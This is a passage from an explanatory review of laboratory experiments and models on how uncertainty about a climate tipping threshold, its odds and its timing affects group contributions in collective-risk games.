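|---|---|---|---|
| Total that is best for the group | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Each player's earnings at that total | €35 | €30 | €32.50 |
| Each player's earnings if nobody gives | €31 | €16 | €16 |
| Average total given | 49 | 77 | 151 |
| Players who gave at least what they pledged | 33% | 18% | 98% |

The theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing in either of the first two columns. In practice, groups gave 28 more chips when there was an uncertain threshold, probably because failing to cooperate cost each player €14 instead of €4. In ordinary linear games, people also tend to give more when cooperation is more valuable to the group.

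The additional chips returned an average of €1.40 to each player but gave almost no protection, because nine of the ten groups still faced certain catastrophe and a loss of €15 each. A quarter of the players under threshold uncertainty bought expensive chips. In groups that finished below 100, this was worse than giving nothing extra, since each of those chips cost €1, earned the group €0.50 and did not reduce the risk of catastrophe. As a share of the total that was best for the group, giving was lower with an uncertain threshold, at 39% compared with 49%.

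Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that warnings about dangerous climate change have probably led countries to cut emissions somewhat more than they would have in response to gradual warming alone, but not by enough to avoid a tipping point. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its players did not compare warnings or emission cuts, but it does show that people can respond to a danger and still fall far short of preventing it.

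### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The model assumes that players are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average earnings, but most of the students were not. In a hypothetical choice between a certain €20 and an even chance of €40 or nothing, 62% of those who had played with an uncertain threshold preferred the certain €20. Risk-averse people should be more willing to pay for safety, but to keep buying expensive chips, a player would have to fear a €15 loss as much as a risk-neutral player fears a €95 loss. Barrett and Dannenberg also found no link between risk aversion and contributions in any treatment, although a single hypothetical question is a crude measure of risk aversion.

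Extreme risk aversion would change the result. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected benefit of cutting emissions can be infinite if the harm from ever larger catastrophes grows faster than their probability falls. Barrett points out that every country would then want to cut emissions as much as possible whatever the others did, so countries would not need to coordinate. His own model rules this out by treating every euro lost as equally bad. To justify limiting how bad a loss can be, he cites Kenneth Arrow's observation that Weitzman's assumption implies an infinite value for a human life, which is inconsistent with how people behave.

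Another assumption is that every threshold in the range is equally likely. This makes cooperation easier in one respect, because a group that reaches the top of the range is completely safe. If the odds follow a bell curve instead, some risk always remains. Barrett argues that it makes little difference whether the curve has thin or fat tails, meaning whether extreme thresholds are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely, because players care about how much the next unit reduces the risk. With the laboratory values, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 6.3 percentage points. Under a normal distribution, that requires a standard deviation of about six chips or less, so players would already have to know the threshold quite closely.

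The shape of the odds can still affect how cooperation fails. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled groups of eight in which each member pays either a tenth of their money or nothing. If too few pay, everyone faces a chance of losing all their money. Higher-earning strategies spread through a population by imitation, and there are no human players.

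When the number of contributors needed is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight, one more contributor has a one-in-nine chance of being the one who meets the threshold, however many others pay. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of loss is above 90%. A player in Barrett and Dannenberg's model likewise weighs the cost of contributing against the small risk it removes.

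Other probability distributions for the threshold produced different results when the chance of loss was exactly 90%. With a bell curve, or with high thresholds more likely, there were two stable outcomes, and the starting number of contributors determined which one the population reached. With low thresholds more likely, some cooperation always survived. A wide range of possible thresholds therefore need not reduce contributions to zero, particularly if low thresholds are more likely.

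The players in the model are also identical, unlike countries. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of China and the United States, whose emissions are so large that the world may be unable to stay below a threshold without their help. If such a country knows where the threshold lies and expects enough others to act, it has good reason to act too, because its choice decides the outcome. Size matters less when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range. A player with ten times as many chips can remove ten times as much risk, but at ten times the cost, so each chip is still a bad buy. But in the laboratory game, a player with far more to lose, €95 or more, would have wanted to buy expensive chips if the rest of the group had brought the total into the range. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had no such players, so the experiment cannot show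 whether one or two of them would have encouraged the rest to contribute or paid while the others free rode.

The assumption that players decide only once has the most evidence against it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used the ten-round game of 2008, with dollars instead of euros and with proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. Groups that missed the threshold always lost 90% of their remaining money. In one treatment, players knew the threshold was $120. In another, it could be anything from $0 to $240.

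Groups gave $119 on average when they knew the threshold and $101 when they did not. Their average chance of avoiding catastrophe fell from 90% to 42%, a large drop but far from the near-total failure in the 2012 experiment. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, an earlier ten-round experiment with the same two treatments found similar chances of 100% and about 42%.

Complete safety would have taken all the players' money, so it was not a sensible goal in this game. The best total for the group was about $107, which would have given it a 44% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Selfish players would have given about $11. Groups therefore came very close to their best total, whereas the 2012 groups gave well under half of theirs. Players in the ten-round game kept cooperating under threshold uncertainty, and catastrophe became more likely mainly because safety became too expensive.

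They did so even though free riding was just as tempting. At the best total, a player who held back a dollar would have gained about $0.50 on average and lost about $0.08 through the added risk. In the 2012 experiment, a player who held back an expensive chip gained €1 and lost €0.20. People may have resisted better because the game was repeated, so they could see whether the others were contributing and stop if they were not. Contributions still fell over the rounds when the threshold was uncertain, especially in the second half.

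The two experiments also differ in other ways. The ten-round experiment used smaller groups, and every dollar they gave reduced the risk. In the 2012 game, the first 100 chips did not reduce the risk, and each chip after that cost ten times as much.

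## How precisely the threshold must be known

In theory, players do not need to know the threshold exactly to cooperate. Research that narrows the range of possible thresholds could restore cooperation, but only if the range falls below the dividing line, which is 15.8 chips with the laboratory values.

### Five ranges with the same average

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in 2014 with 500 students in Magdeburg, split into five treatments of ten groups of ten. Each student faced only one range. They kept the rules of the 2012 game and reused its results for a threshold of 150 and for a range of 100 to 200. In three new treatments, the threshold could lie anywhere from 145 to 155, from 140 to 160, or from 135 to 165. The average was 150 in every treatment, and only the width of the range differed.

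The theory predicts a break between a width of 10 and a width of 20 because an expensive chip is worth buying at the first width but not at the second. The chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer. If the range is 10 chips wide and the group's total lies within it, one more chip also lowers the chance of the €15 loss by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer on average, for a net gain of €0.55. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip lowers the chance by only five points, which is worth €0.75, and the buyer loses €0.20.

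| Possible thresholds | Width | Average loss the chip saves its buyer | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15, if the chip completes the total | €14.05 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.50 | €0.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.75 | −€0.20 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.50 | −€0.45 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.15 | −€0.80 |

The group gains from each chip at every width. At a width of 20, a €1 chip brings the ten players €8 in total, with €0.50 from returns and €7.50 from lower expected losses. The buyer loses only 20 cents on it. Yet the theory predicts that selfish players who use their pledges to coordinate will give 155 chips when the width is 10 and none when it is 20.

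### How giving changed with the width

| Possible thresholds | Best total for the group | Average total | Lowest and highest group | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Outcome for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 98% | 8 safe |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 148 and 160 | 80% | 4 fully safe, 6 with a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | 80 and 139 | 55% | none safe |
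| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | 68 and 130 | 46% | none safe |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 18% | 1 with a 7% chance |

Groups that knew the threshold only to within a range of 10 chips did about as well as groups that knew it exactly. They had a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe on average. With a range of 20, every group failed. None gave more than 139 chips, just below the lowest possible threshold, while every group with the narrower range gave at least 148. Such a complete separation would almost never occur by chance, even with only ten groups per treatment.

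The groups with the narrower range succeeded even though their cost was harder to divide. Complete safety required 155 chips, or 15.5 each, and players could not split a chip, so the most even division was for five players to give 16 and five to give 15, with no rule for who should give more. With a range of 140 to 160, everyone could give 16. Players saw this, as 69% proposed a total of exactly 160 and 64% pledged 16. These groups had an obvious plan and did not carry it out, so difficulty in agreeing on a plan cannot explain their failure.

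Before the wheel spun, the students facing an uncertain threshold guessed where it would land, and the average guess was within one chip of 150 in all four treatments. Students were about equally confident in their guesses and equally averse to risk across treatments. Psychologists had suggested that people take too much from a shared resource of uncertain size because a wider range leads them to overestimate how much there is. Similar wishful thinking here would have led students with wide ranges to guess low, but on average they did not.

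People in ordinary linear games give about half their money at first, despite a much stronger temptation than the 20 cents a chip here. The small temptation probably did so much damage because a few free riders could make everyone else's spending useless. If all ten players plan to give 16 chips and four of them keep their six expensive ones, the total drops to 136, below any possible threshold, and the other six players have each spent €6 on expensive chips that give no protection. A player therefore had to trust at least six of the other nine to keep to the plan. At a width of 20, a third of players still gave the full 16, while 38% gave either nothing or exactly ten, the number of cheap chips.

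The students' explanations fit this account. At a width of 10, 1% named distrust or resignation as the main reason for what they gave, compared with 17% at a width of 20 and 30% at a width of 100. Asked whether other players had betrayed their trust, 14% answered "very much" at a width of 10 and 30% at a width of 20. The share fell to 16% at a width of 100, probably because those players had expected little from the others.

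Players pledged slightly more as the range widened but kept their pledges less often. Pledges also became a poorer guide to what a player would contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg found that the rank correlation between pledges and contributions fell from 0.59 at a width of 10 to 0.33 at a width of 20 and about zero at a width of 30.

Players' reactions to low pledges also depended on how precisely they knew the threshold. When a group knew the threshold was 150 but had pledged less, players gave more than they had promised and filled the gap. At a width of 10, some players responded to low pledges by raising their contributions and others by cutting them. At the larger widths, how much players gave relative to their own pledges was not clearly related to what the group had pledged.

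### Narrowing the range during play

These students knew the width of the range before they made their only decision. In reality, scientists might narrow the range only after countries had spent years cooperating or failing to. Scientists hope to narrow it with early warning signals, measurable signs that a system is losing its ability to recover from disturbances and may be close to a tipping point.

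Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of such warnings in their 2025 experiment. The 240 participants, recruited on the University of Western Australia campus, played the ten-round game in groups of six, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Two treatments were the ones already described, with a known threshold of $120 or a range of $0 to $240. The other two also began with the wide range, but after round 5 players received an unexpected message that narrowed it. The new range was $84 to $156 (within 30% of the average) in one treatment and $108 to $132 (within 10%) in the other. Players then made new proposals and pledges for the whole game.

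| Threshold | Average group total | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The more precise warning increased giving, which jumped in round 6 and then declined slowly. Over the second half of the game, giving was clearly higher than in groups that received no warning. The effect on success is less certain. Seven of ten groups reached $120, compared with three of ten without a warning, but this difference is not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one at least as large about 18% of the time. Hurlstone and colleagues expect that a larger experiment would have confirmed the gain, which is plausible given the rise in contributions, but it could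 also show a smaller gain.

The less precise warning had no reliable effect. Groups that received it gave $8 more than those without a warning, which could easily be chance, but their odds of avoiding catastrophe were slightly worse because the warning had ruled out every threshold below $84. A total of $109 gives a 46% chance of safety if the threshold can be anything from $0 to $240, but only a 35% chance if it lies between $84 and $156. The share of groups that gave at least $120 is therefore a better measure of how a warning affected behavior than the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which also depends on the range of possible thresholds.

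Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 needed to rule out catastrophe. Proposals stayed close to $120, or $20 each, which left an even chance of catastrophe and an expected final payoff of $11 per player. Giving $22 each would have removed the danger and raised that payoff to $18. Free riding can't be the whole explanation, because a player who held back $2 from a group that was otherwise fully safe would have gained only about 50 cents on average. Players seem to have treated the average of the range as a target, much as they would have treated a known threshold.

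### Why the two games need different precision

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that both experiments require the threshold to be known to within somewhere between 30% and 10%, but their percentages are calculated differently for each. They describe the 2014 ranges of 145 to 155 and 135 to 165 as 10% and 30% uncertainty, though 10 and 30 are the widths of the ranges in chips. Measured as a distance from the average, as in the 2025 experiment, the ranges are within about 3% and 10%. The warning that raised giving in 2025 was therefore only as precise as the range of 135 to 165, with which all ten groups failed in 2014.

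This is partly because catastrophe in the one-shot game costs a fixed €15 however much a player has kept, while in the ten-round game it takes 90% of whatever the player has left. A dollar kept in the ten-round game is therefore worth only ten cents if the group fails, so giving it away costs the player less when failure is likely than when success is likely. For selfish players, the incentives to give and to keep balance at some total inside the range, so their giving need not drop to zero as soon as complete safety stops being an equilibrium.

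In the supplement to the 2025 experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues work out this total on the simplifying assumption that all players are identical, care only about average earnings and give the same amount in every round. For N players who each start with X and keep a share τ of their remaining money after a catastrophe, the total is

N / (N + 1) × [(Qmin − τ × Qmax) / (1 − τ) + X].

With six players, $40 each and τ = 0.1, the formula gives a predicted total of about $125 when the threshold range is $108 to $132, $99 when it is $84 to $156, and $11 when it is $0 to $240. Each extra dollar of width lowers the predicted total by about 52 cents, without any sudden drop. Complete safety is an equilibrium only if the range is narrower than about $17, but groups facing a slightly wider range should still come close to it.

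The groups that received the precise warning gave $124, almost exactly the predicted amount. Groups with wider ranges gave more than the formula predicts. Selfish calculation therefore explains why cooperation can survive a modest loss of precision, but not why it lasted in the ten-round game.

### Warnings that bring the threshold closer

A warning could also reveal that the danger is nearer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this case in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), with 750 people recruited online who played in groups of five. Each treatment had 25 groups, many more than in the earlier experiments. Players started with 40 tokens worth £0.50 each and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. As before, players lost 90% of what they had left if their group missed the threshold, and they made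 proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6.

In the four treatments with fixed rules, the threshold was either 100 tokens (half of the group's money) or 150 tokens (three quarters of it). For each threshold, some groups knew the exact value and others knew only a range extending 50 tokens either side of it. In the two warning treatments, groups began with a range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned after round 5 that the true range was 135 to 165 or 145 to 155.

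| Threshold | Best total for the group | Total selfish players would give | Groups that gave at least 100 | Groups that gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | not compared |
| 50 to 150 | 119 | 66 | 80% | not compared |
| Known to be 150 | 150 | 150 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 144 | 107 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 165 | 143 | 96% | 28% |
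| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 155 | 153 | 100% | 36% |

The table gives 96% instead of the paper's 90%, which is impossible with 25 groups. The paper's significance test matches 24 successes out of 25, or 96%.

Players in both warning treatments gave much more after the warning, and in the second half they gave more than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. But before the warning, their contributions were in line with the best total for a range of 50 to 150, which would put a group at about 60 tokens halfway through. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in the remaining five rounds, so such a group would have to give 90 of those 100 to reach 150 and could not reach 165 at all. Groups with a warning reached 150 about as often as groups that had known of the higher range from the start.

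Hurlstone and colleagues tentatively treat the 100-token threshold as the 2 °C limit and the 150-token threshold as the 1.5 °C limit. They conclude that a precise warning could help countries keep warming below 2 °C even if it exceeds 1.5 °C. The experiment supports this only if 2 °C remains a separate danger threshold. In the game, the original threshold no longer mattered after the warning, because the new one was at least 135 tokens. A group that stopped at 100 tokens met the original threshold but still lost 90% of its remaining money.

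Climate scientists may also be unable to give warnings this precise. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that early warning signals can fail to appear, give false alarms, or come too late for emission cuts to help. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) discuss the limits of the usual statistical signals and alternative explanations for those signals.

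### When uncertainty does not reduce giving

In the treatments without a warning at the lower threshold, groups that faced a range of 50 to 150 gave no less than groups that knew the threshold was 100, which conflicts with most earlier experiments. Of the groups that faced the range, 80% reached 100 tokens, compared with all 25 groups that knew the threshold, but this difference is borderline statistically significant.

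Hurlstone and colleagues explain the result by the width of the range and by whether groups reach the cooperative equilibrium, which is the total that maximizes their combined expected earnings, or the Nash equilibrium for selfish players. In the 2025 experiment, where the range was as wide as the group's entire funds, the cooperative equilibrium was below the $120 required under certainty. Even groups that reached it would therefore have given less under uncertainty.

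In the 2026 experiment, the range of possible thresholds was half as wide relative to the group's money, and its lowest value was 50 tokens instead of zero. The best total for the group was 119 tokens, above the 100 required under certainty. Uncertainty should have reduced giving only if players acted selfishly, in which case the group would have given 66 tokens. Actual contributions fitted the 119-token prediction. The same reasoning explains why giving did fall at the higher threshold, where the best total was 144 tokens under uncertainty and 150 under certainty.

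This account covers both experiments, but it has gaps. If groups aimed for the best total, those with an uncertain threshold should have given about 19 tokens more than those who knew it was 100, but the experiment found no significant difference. The account also doesn't explain why groups reach the cooperative outcome when each member would gain by giving less. Repetition is a likely cause, but neither experiment compared repeated play with a single decision.

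Even when uncertainty didn't reduce giving, it made the same contributions less likely to prevent catastrophe. A group that gave 100 tokens was safe if the threshold was known to be 100, but faced an even chance of catastrophe if the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150. A group that gave the best total for that range, 119 tokens, would still have failed 31% of the time.

### When certainty is not enough

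At the higher threshold, 36% of the groups that knew exactly how much they had to raise failed to raise it. Hurlstone and colleagues regard this as the first experimental evidence that knowing the threshold with certainty may not be enough for groups to reach it when it is higher. Barrett and Dannenberg had already noted, from reviews of ordinary threshold games, that higher thresholds lead people to give more but also make failure more likely. The poor groups without a deadline in the 2011 experiment on intermediate targets fit this pattern.

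The payoffs suggest why 150 tokens was so much harder to reach than 100.

| | Threshold of 100 | Threshold of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps after a fair share and success | 20 | 10 |
| Player keeps if nobody gives | 4 | 4 |
| Each of four players keeps if the fifth gives nothing and they make up the difference | 15 | 2.5 |

At the higher threshold, success was still worth more than failure, but four players covering for a fifth who gave nothing would have ended with less than if nobody had given anything. At the lower threshold, the four would have kept nearly four times as much as if nobody had given, so one free rider did not have to make the group fail.

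The available choices also made the lower threshold easier to reach. Five players who each give 2 tokens in every round reach exactly 100. To reach 150 with equal shares, each player must give 4 tokens in half the rounds and 2 in the other half, which is a less obvious plan. Even the first pledges typically totaled less than 150, although everyone knew that 150 was required.

Knowing the exact threshold also helped when the threshold was high, although it did not guarantee success. Of the groups that knew the threshold was 150 tokens, 64% gave that much, compared with 28% of those facing a range of 100 to 200. A gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of uncertainty on cooperation, because 150 tokens was the obvious goal for groups that knew the threshold but slightly more than the best total for groups that knew only the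 range.

### Early and late pledges

In both ten-round experiments, pledges made halfway through predicted the group's total better than pledges made at the start. For the 2025 experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues compared all 40 groups, taking both sets of proposals and pledges into account. An extra dollar pledged in round 6 was associated with 93 cents more in contributions, compared with 26 cents for round 1, an estimate not reliably different from zero. Proposals from neither round predicted contributions, probably because nearly all of them were close to $120.

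In 2026, Hurlstone and colleagues found that the second proposals and second pledges predicted contributions, but the first ones did not. The main exception was the treatment with the most precise warning, where later pledges and contributions varied too little between groups to show a relationship. The researchers suggest that governments should submit new national pledges whenever an early warning arrives.

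Later pledges should be more accurate, since players have seen how the others behave and, in some treatments, have better information about the threshold. But part of the improvement comes from counting money that players had given before they made the second pledge. Each pledge covered all ten rounds, as does the total that both analyses predict, and by round 6 players had already made half of their decisions. A player who had given $6 and a player who had given $14 would naturally pledge different totals, even if both planned to give the same amount from then on. A stricter test would use the second pledge to predict only what players gave afterwards.

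### A sharp break or a gradual decline

In the one-shot experiment, giving dropped steeply near the dividing line and declined slowly beyond it. As the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, the average total fell by 3.6 chips per chip added to the range. It fell by less than half a chip per chip added between 20 and 30, and by about half a chip between 30 and 100. The theory predicts the steep drop but not the slow decline, because selfish players should give nothing at any width beyond the line.

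Trust and honesty declined more gradually. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98% to 80% inside the dividing line, where the theory predicts no change, then to 55% just beyond it, and kept falling as the range widened. The share who said they had trusted the others "very much" was 47% both when the threshold was known and when the range had a width of 10, then 27%, 29% and 10% as the range widened further.

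Success rates make the break look sharper than it was. When the threshold lies between 140 and 160 chips, groups that give 80 and groups that give 139 both have no chance of avoiding catastrophe. Groups facing that range gave 117 chips on average, which would have given them a 17% chance if the range had been 100 to 200. Fewer totals give an intermediate chance when the range is narrow, so a moderate fall in giving can take a group from near-certain success to no chance at all.

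Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed twelve earlier experiments, which suggest a more gradual effect. Moderate increases in uncertainty generally had no significant effect. Most of the experiments used groups of five, did not let players communicate, and had each player face several ranges. Some used ordinary threshold games. In others, players made claims on a shared resource of unknown size and received nothing if their total claims exceeded it. In one of these resource games, the average size stayed at 500 units while the range widened in steps from 495–505 to 220–780. Players took more only when the range became very wide.

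The 2025 experiment also fits a gradual decline, with average totals of $124, $109 and $101 at final widths of $24, $72 and $240, although players in the first two cases learned the final range only halfway through. A sharp break is well supported only for the one-shot game, where catastrophe costs a fixed amount and the last chips needed are expensive. Even for that game, the evidence comes from ten groups at each width, and no treatment used a width between 10 and 20 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied only the width, so they did not test the theoretical prediction that groups facing a range of 140 to 160, or even 135 to 165, would succeed if the loss were €30.

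## Unknown odds, uncertain timing and cases where uncertainty helps

In the experiments on uncertain thresholds described so far, players knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but nobody knows the odds that an ice sheet will collapse at one temperature rather than another.

### Known and unknown odds

Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and a player wins €10 by drawing a red one. If the player knows there are 50 of each, the odds are known, which economists call risk. If the player doesn't know how many are red, the odds are unknown, which economists call ambiguity. Most people prefer the bag with known odds, even though a player with no reason to expect more of one color in the other bag has no reason to prefer either. Daniel Ellsberg made this puzzle famous in 1961.

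Players who dislike unknown odds could give less in a threshold game. A very cautious player might plan for the worst case, in which the threshold lies just above whatever the group gives. Every contribution would then be wasted, so the safest choice would be to give nothing.

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues tested the effect of unknown odds with 180 students in Magdeburg in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014). They used the ten-round game of 2008, except that groups that missed the threshold always lost 90% of their remaining money. Before rounds 1 and 6, each player proposed a total for the group but did not pledge an individual amount.

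Ten groups played each of three treatments. In the first, players knew the threshold was €120. In the second, there were 13 possible thresholds, from €0 to €240 in steps of €20. The experimenters put four balls for each value into a bag, and a volunteer drew one after the game. In the third, a student in another room divided 52 balls among the 13 values before the game as he or she liked, without knowing what the balls were for. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the result, so players had no reason to suspect that someone was hiding the odds from them.

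| | Threshold known to be €120 | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first proposal | €122 | €124 | €123 |
| Average total given | €121 | €101 | €83 |
| Lowest and highest group | €120 and €126 | €58 and €122 | €26 and €118 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Groups that gave at least €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | none |
| Average chance of avoiding the loss | 100% | 43% | 36%, if all thresholds had been equally likely |

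Groups with known odds gave about €100, the total that was best for the group. Selfish players would have given €40 at most. Groups with unknown odds gave €18 less on average and differed more from one another. But with only ten groups in each treatment, chance alone would produce such a gap about 19% of the time.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), an earlier report on the same experiment, includes two more treatments that strengthen the case. In one, the threshold came from a bag in which values near €120 were the most likely, and groups that knew the bag's contents gave €99. In the other, 12 participants each secretly chose one more ball to add to a similar bag, and groups gave €84. Across both comparisons, groups with unknown odds gave about €17 less than groups with known odds. Chance would produce a gap that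 large only about 3% of the time.

Other experiments on unknown odds have had mixed results. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. They report that some studies found better outcomes when groups knew the odds, while others found no significant difference. Unknown odds probably reduce giving, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that hiding the threshold does.

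### Early giving and equal shares

Proposals were nearly identical in the three main treatments, so they could not explain why some groups coped with uncertainty and others did not. First-round contributions predicted later contributions better. When the threshold was uncertain, each extra euro a group gave in round 1 was associated with €5.65 more over the other nine rounds, compared with €0.66 for each extra euro in the average first proposal. The group with the lowest total in the whole experiment, €26, gave €6 in round 1, while the most generous group with unknown odds gave €14 in round 1 and €118 in total.

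By contrast, groups that knew the threshold gave more later if they had started slowly, because they knew how much was missing and what they would lose without it. Groups with an uncertain threshold had no definite amount to aim for. Those with unknown odds were also less likely to start well, with half giving at least €12 in the first round, compared with 80% of groups in each of the other two main treatments.

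Across all five treatments, 31 of the 50 groups gave at least €12 in round 1. Every member gave something in 20 of these groups, and the other 11 had a single free rider. Dannenberg and colleagues measured inequality in contributions with an index that is zero when everyone gives the same amount. It averaged 0.09 when players knew the threshold, 0.18 when all thresholds were equally likely and 0.22 when the odds were unknown. In these two uncertain treatments, groups with more unequal contributions gave much less in total. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since six players who give €6 in total, in steps of €2, cannot split it equally.

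Players' explanations suggest that unequal giving also discouraged them. Only 3% of those who knew the threshold said they had given less than planned because the others gave little, compared with 25% when the odds were known and 40% when they were unknown.

Dannenberg and colleagues argue that early contributions win trust because, unlike proposals, they cost money. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a group with more cooperative members would start high and keep giving even if nobody influenced anyone else. But some players said they had cut their contributions in response to others, which supports the idea that early behavior matters.

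### Not knowing when the game ends

A group may know how much money it must raise but not how long it has to raise it. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) studied this situation with 41 groups of six. The threshold was always 120 units of experimental money, and apart from the timing, the rules matched those of the 2008 treatment with a 90% chance of loss.

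In the first treatment, the game lasted exactly ten rounds. In the second, it could end after round 8 or any later round, with a one-in-three chance each time. In the third, it could end after round 6 or any later round, with a one-in-five chance each time. The average length was ten rounds in all three, and players knew this.

Uncertain timing should do less damage than an uncertain threshold because a group can protect itself by giving the same total sooner. To be sure of reaching 120 units in time, a group must give 15 units a round if the game might end after round 8, and 20 if it might end after round 6. Giving 20 a round is hard to keep up because six players can give at most 24.

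Players did contribute sooner, especially when the end was most uncertain. Eight of the 12 groups with a fixed end reached the threshold. Groups in the second treatment did about as well, but those in the third succeeded less often. A group in the third treatment that contributed 12 units a round, just enough to reach the threshold in ten rounds, had a 59% chance of the game ending too soon. Chance may also have contributed to the difference, since each treatment had only 12 to 15 groups.

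Timing uncertainty made contributions less equal. In successful groups, fewer players gave exactly the fair share of 20 units. Players in these groups also gave more after rounds in which the others had given a lot, a pattern that did not appear in successful groups with a fixed end. Timing uncertainty differs from the intermediate targets discussed earlier, which also made players contribute sooner but barely improved the final result. With those targets, players always knew that they had later rounds in which to catch up.

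### A gradual chance of loss and unequal wealth

An uncertain threshold weakens the incentive to contribute and removes a clear goal, and Brown and Kroll (2017) separated these two effects. In their experiment, 378 students at Colorado State University played in groups of six. Each group played a ten-round game three times, without proposals or pledges, and a random draw decided which game counted for payment.

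In the first version, the threshold was $120, and groups that missed it had a 50% chance of losing everything. In the second, players still knew that $120 would make them safe, but the chance of loss fell steadily as they gave more, from 100% at $0 to zero at $120. In the third, groups that missed the threshold always lost everything, but the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $120.

The second and third versions describe the same gamble in different words. In both, a group that gives $90 has a 25% chance of loss. Both are also prisoners' dilemmas. If five players have given $20 each, a sixth who also gives $20 keeps $20 for certain, while one who gives nothing has a five-in-six chance of keeping $40, or $33 on average. Selfish players would give about $36 in total.

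| Version | Average total, equal money | Groups that gave $120, equal money | Groups that gave $120, unequal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120, 50% chance of loss below it | $113 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of loss falls gradually to zero at $120 | $110 | 25% | 55% |
| Threshold anywhere from $0 to $120 | $94 | none | none |

Groups gave far more than selfish players would have, and they gave more in the second version than in the third, although the payoffs were identical. An uncertain threshold therefore seems to reduce giving both by making free riding more attractive and by leaving players without a target.

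Groups in the third version were about as likely to keep their money as groups in the first, although the last row makes the third version look worse. A group that gave $94 in the third version had a 78% chance of keeping its money. In the first version the chance was about 80%, because four in ten groups missed the threshold and those groups lost everything half the time.

In the groups with unequal money, three players started with $50 and three with $30. The inequality made no significant difference in the first or third version, but it more than doubled the success rate in the second. Brown and Kroll could not explain this increase and suspected it was an anomaly. Caution is reasonable because the 33 attempts by unequal groups came from only 11 groups that each played three times.

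### How uncertainty can raise giving

Older research viewed uncertainty more favorably. It studies groups that gain a benefit if enough members contribute, such as neighbors who need an unknown number of signatures to get a project approved. A player is pivotal if the group succeeds with that player's contribution and fails without it.

Suppose a contribution costs c and the benefit is worth v to each player. A contribution changes the outcome only if it is pivotal, so a player who cares only about average earnings should contribute when

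chance of being pivotal ≥ c / v.

If the benefit is worth five times the cost, contributing is worthwhile only if a player has at least a one-in-five chance of deciding whether the threshold is met. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) gives an example with five players who can each contribute one token. The threshold averages three tokens, and all thresholds in the range are equally likely. The table shows how many players contribute in the equilibrium with the most contributions.

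| Cost as a share of the benefit | Exactly 3 needed | 2 to 4 needed | 1 to 5 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 15% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When players know that three tokens are needed, a fourth is useless. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be two, three or four, a fourth token has a one-in-three chance of being decisive, so it is worth giving if it costs less than a third of the benefit. But the third token, which was certain to be decisive when the threshold was known, now also has only a one-in-three chance, so nobody contributes if a token costs 45% of the benefit.

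Uncertainty can therefore raise giving without helping the group. When players know the threshold, three tokens secure the benefit. When the threshold could be as high as four, the group must give four tokens to be sure of the same benefit, so the extra giving only makes up for the lack of information.

McBride (2006), in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty*, proved that for a large class of probability distributions, more uncertainty raises equilibrium giving if the benefit is valuable enough. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, had earlier found that when players can choose how much to give, giving always falls short of what is best for the group once uncertainty is large enough. For some distributions, even a tiny amount of uncertainty has this effect.

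Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line follows from the same rule, because contributing a chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by exactly the chance that the chip is pivotal. Their model also predicts slightly more giving when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and none when it is wide. The theories therefore agree that a little uncertainty can raise giving and a lot can eliminate it. The amount that eliminates giving depends on the cost of contributing and the size of the loss.

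### Tests of the pivotality theory

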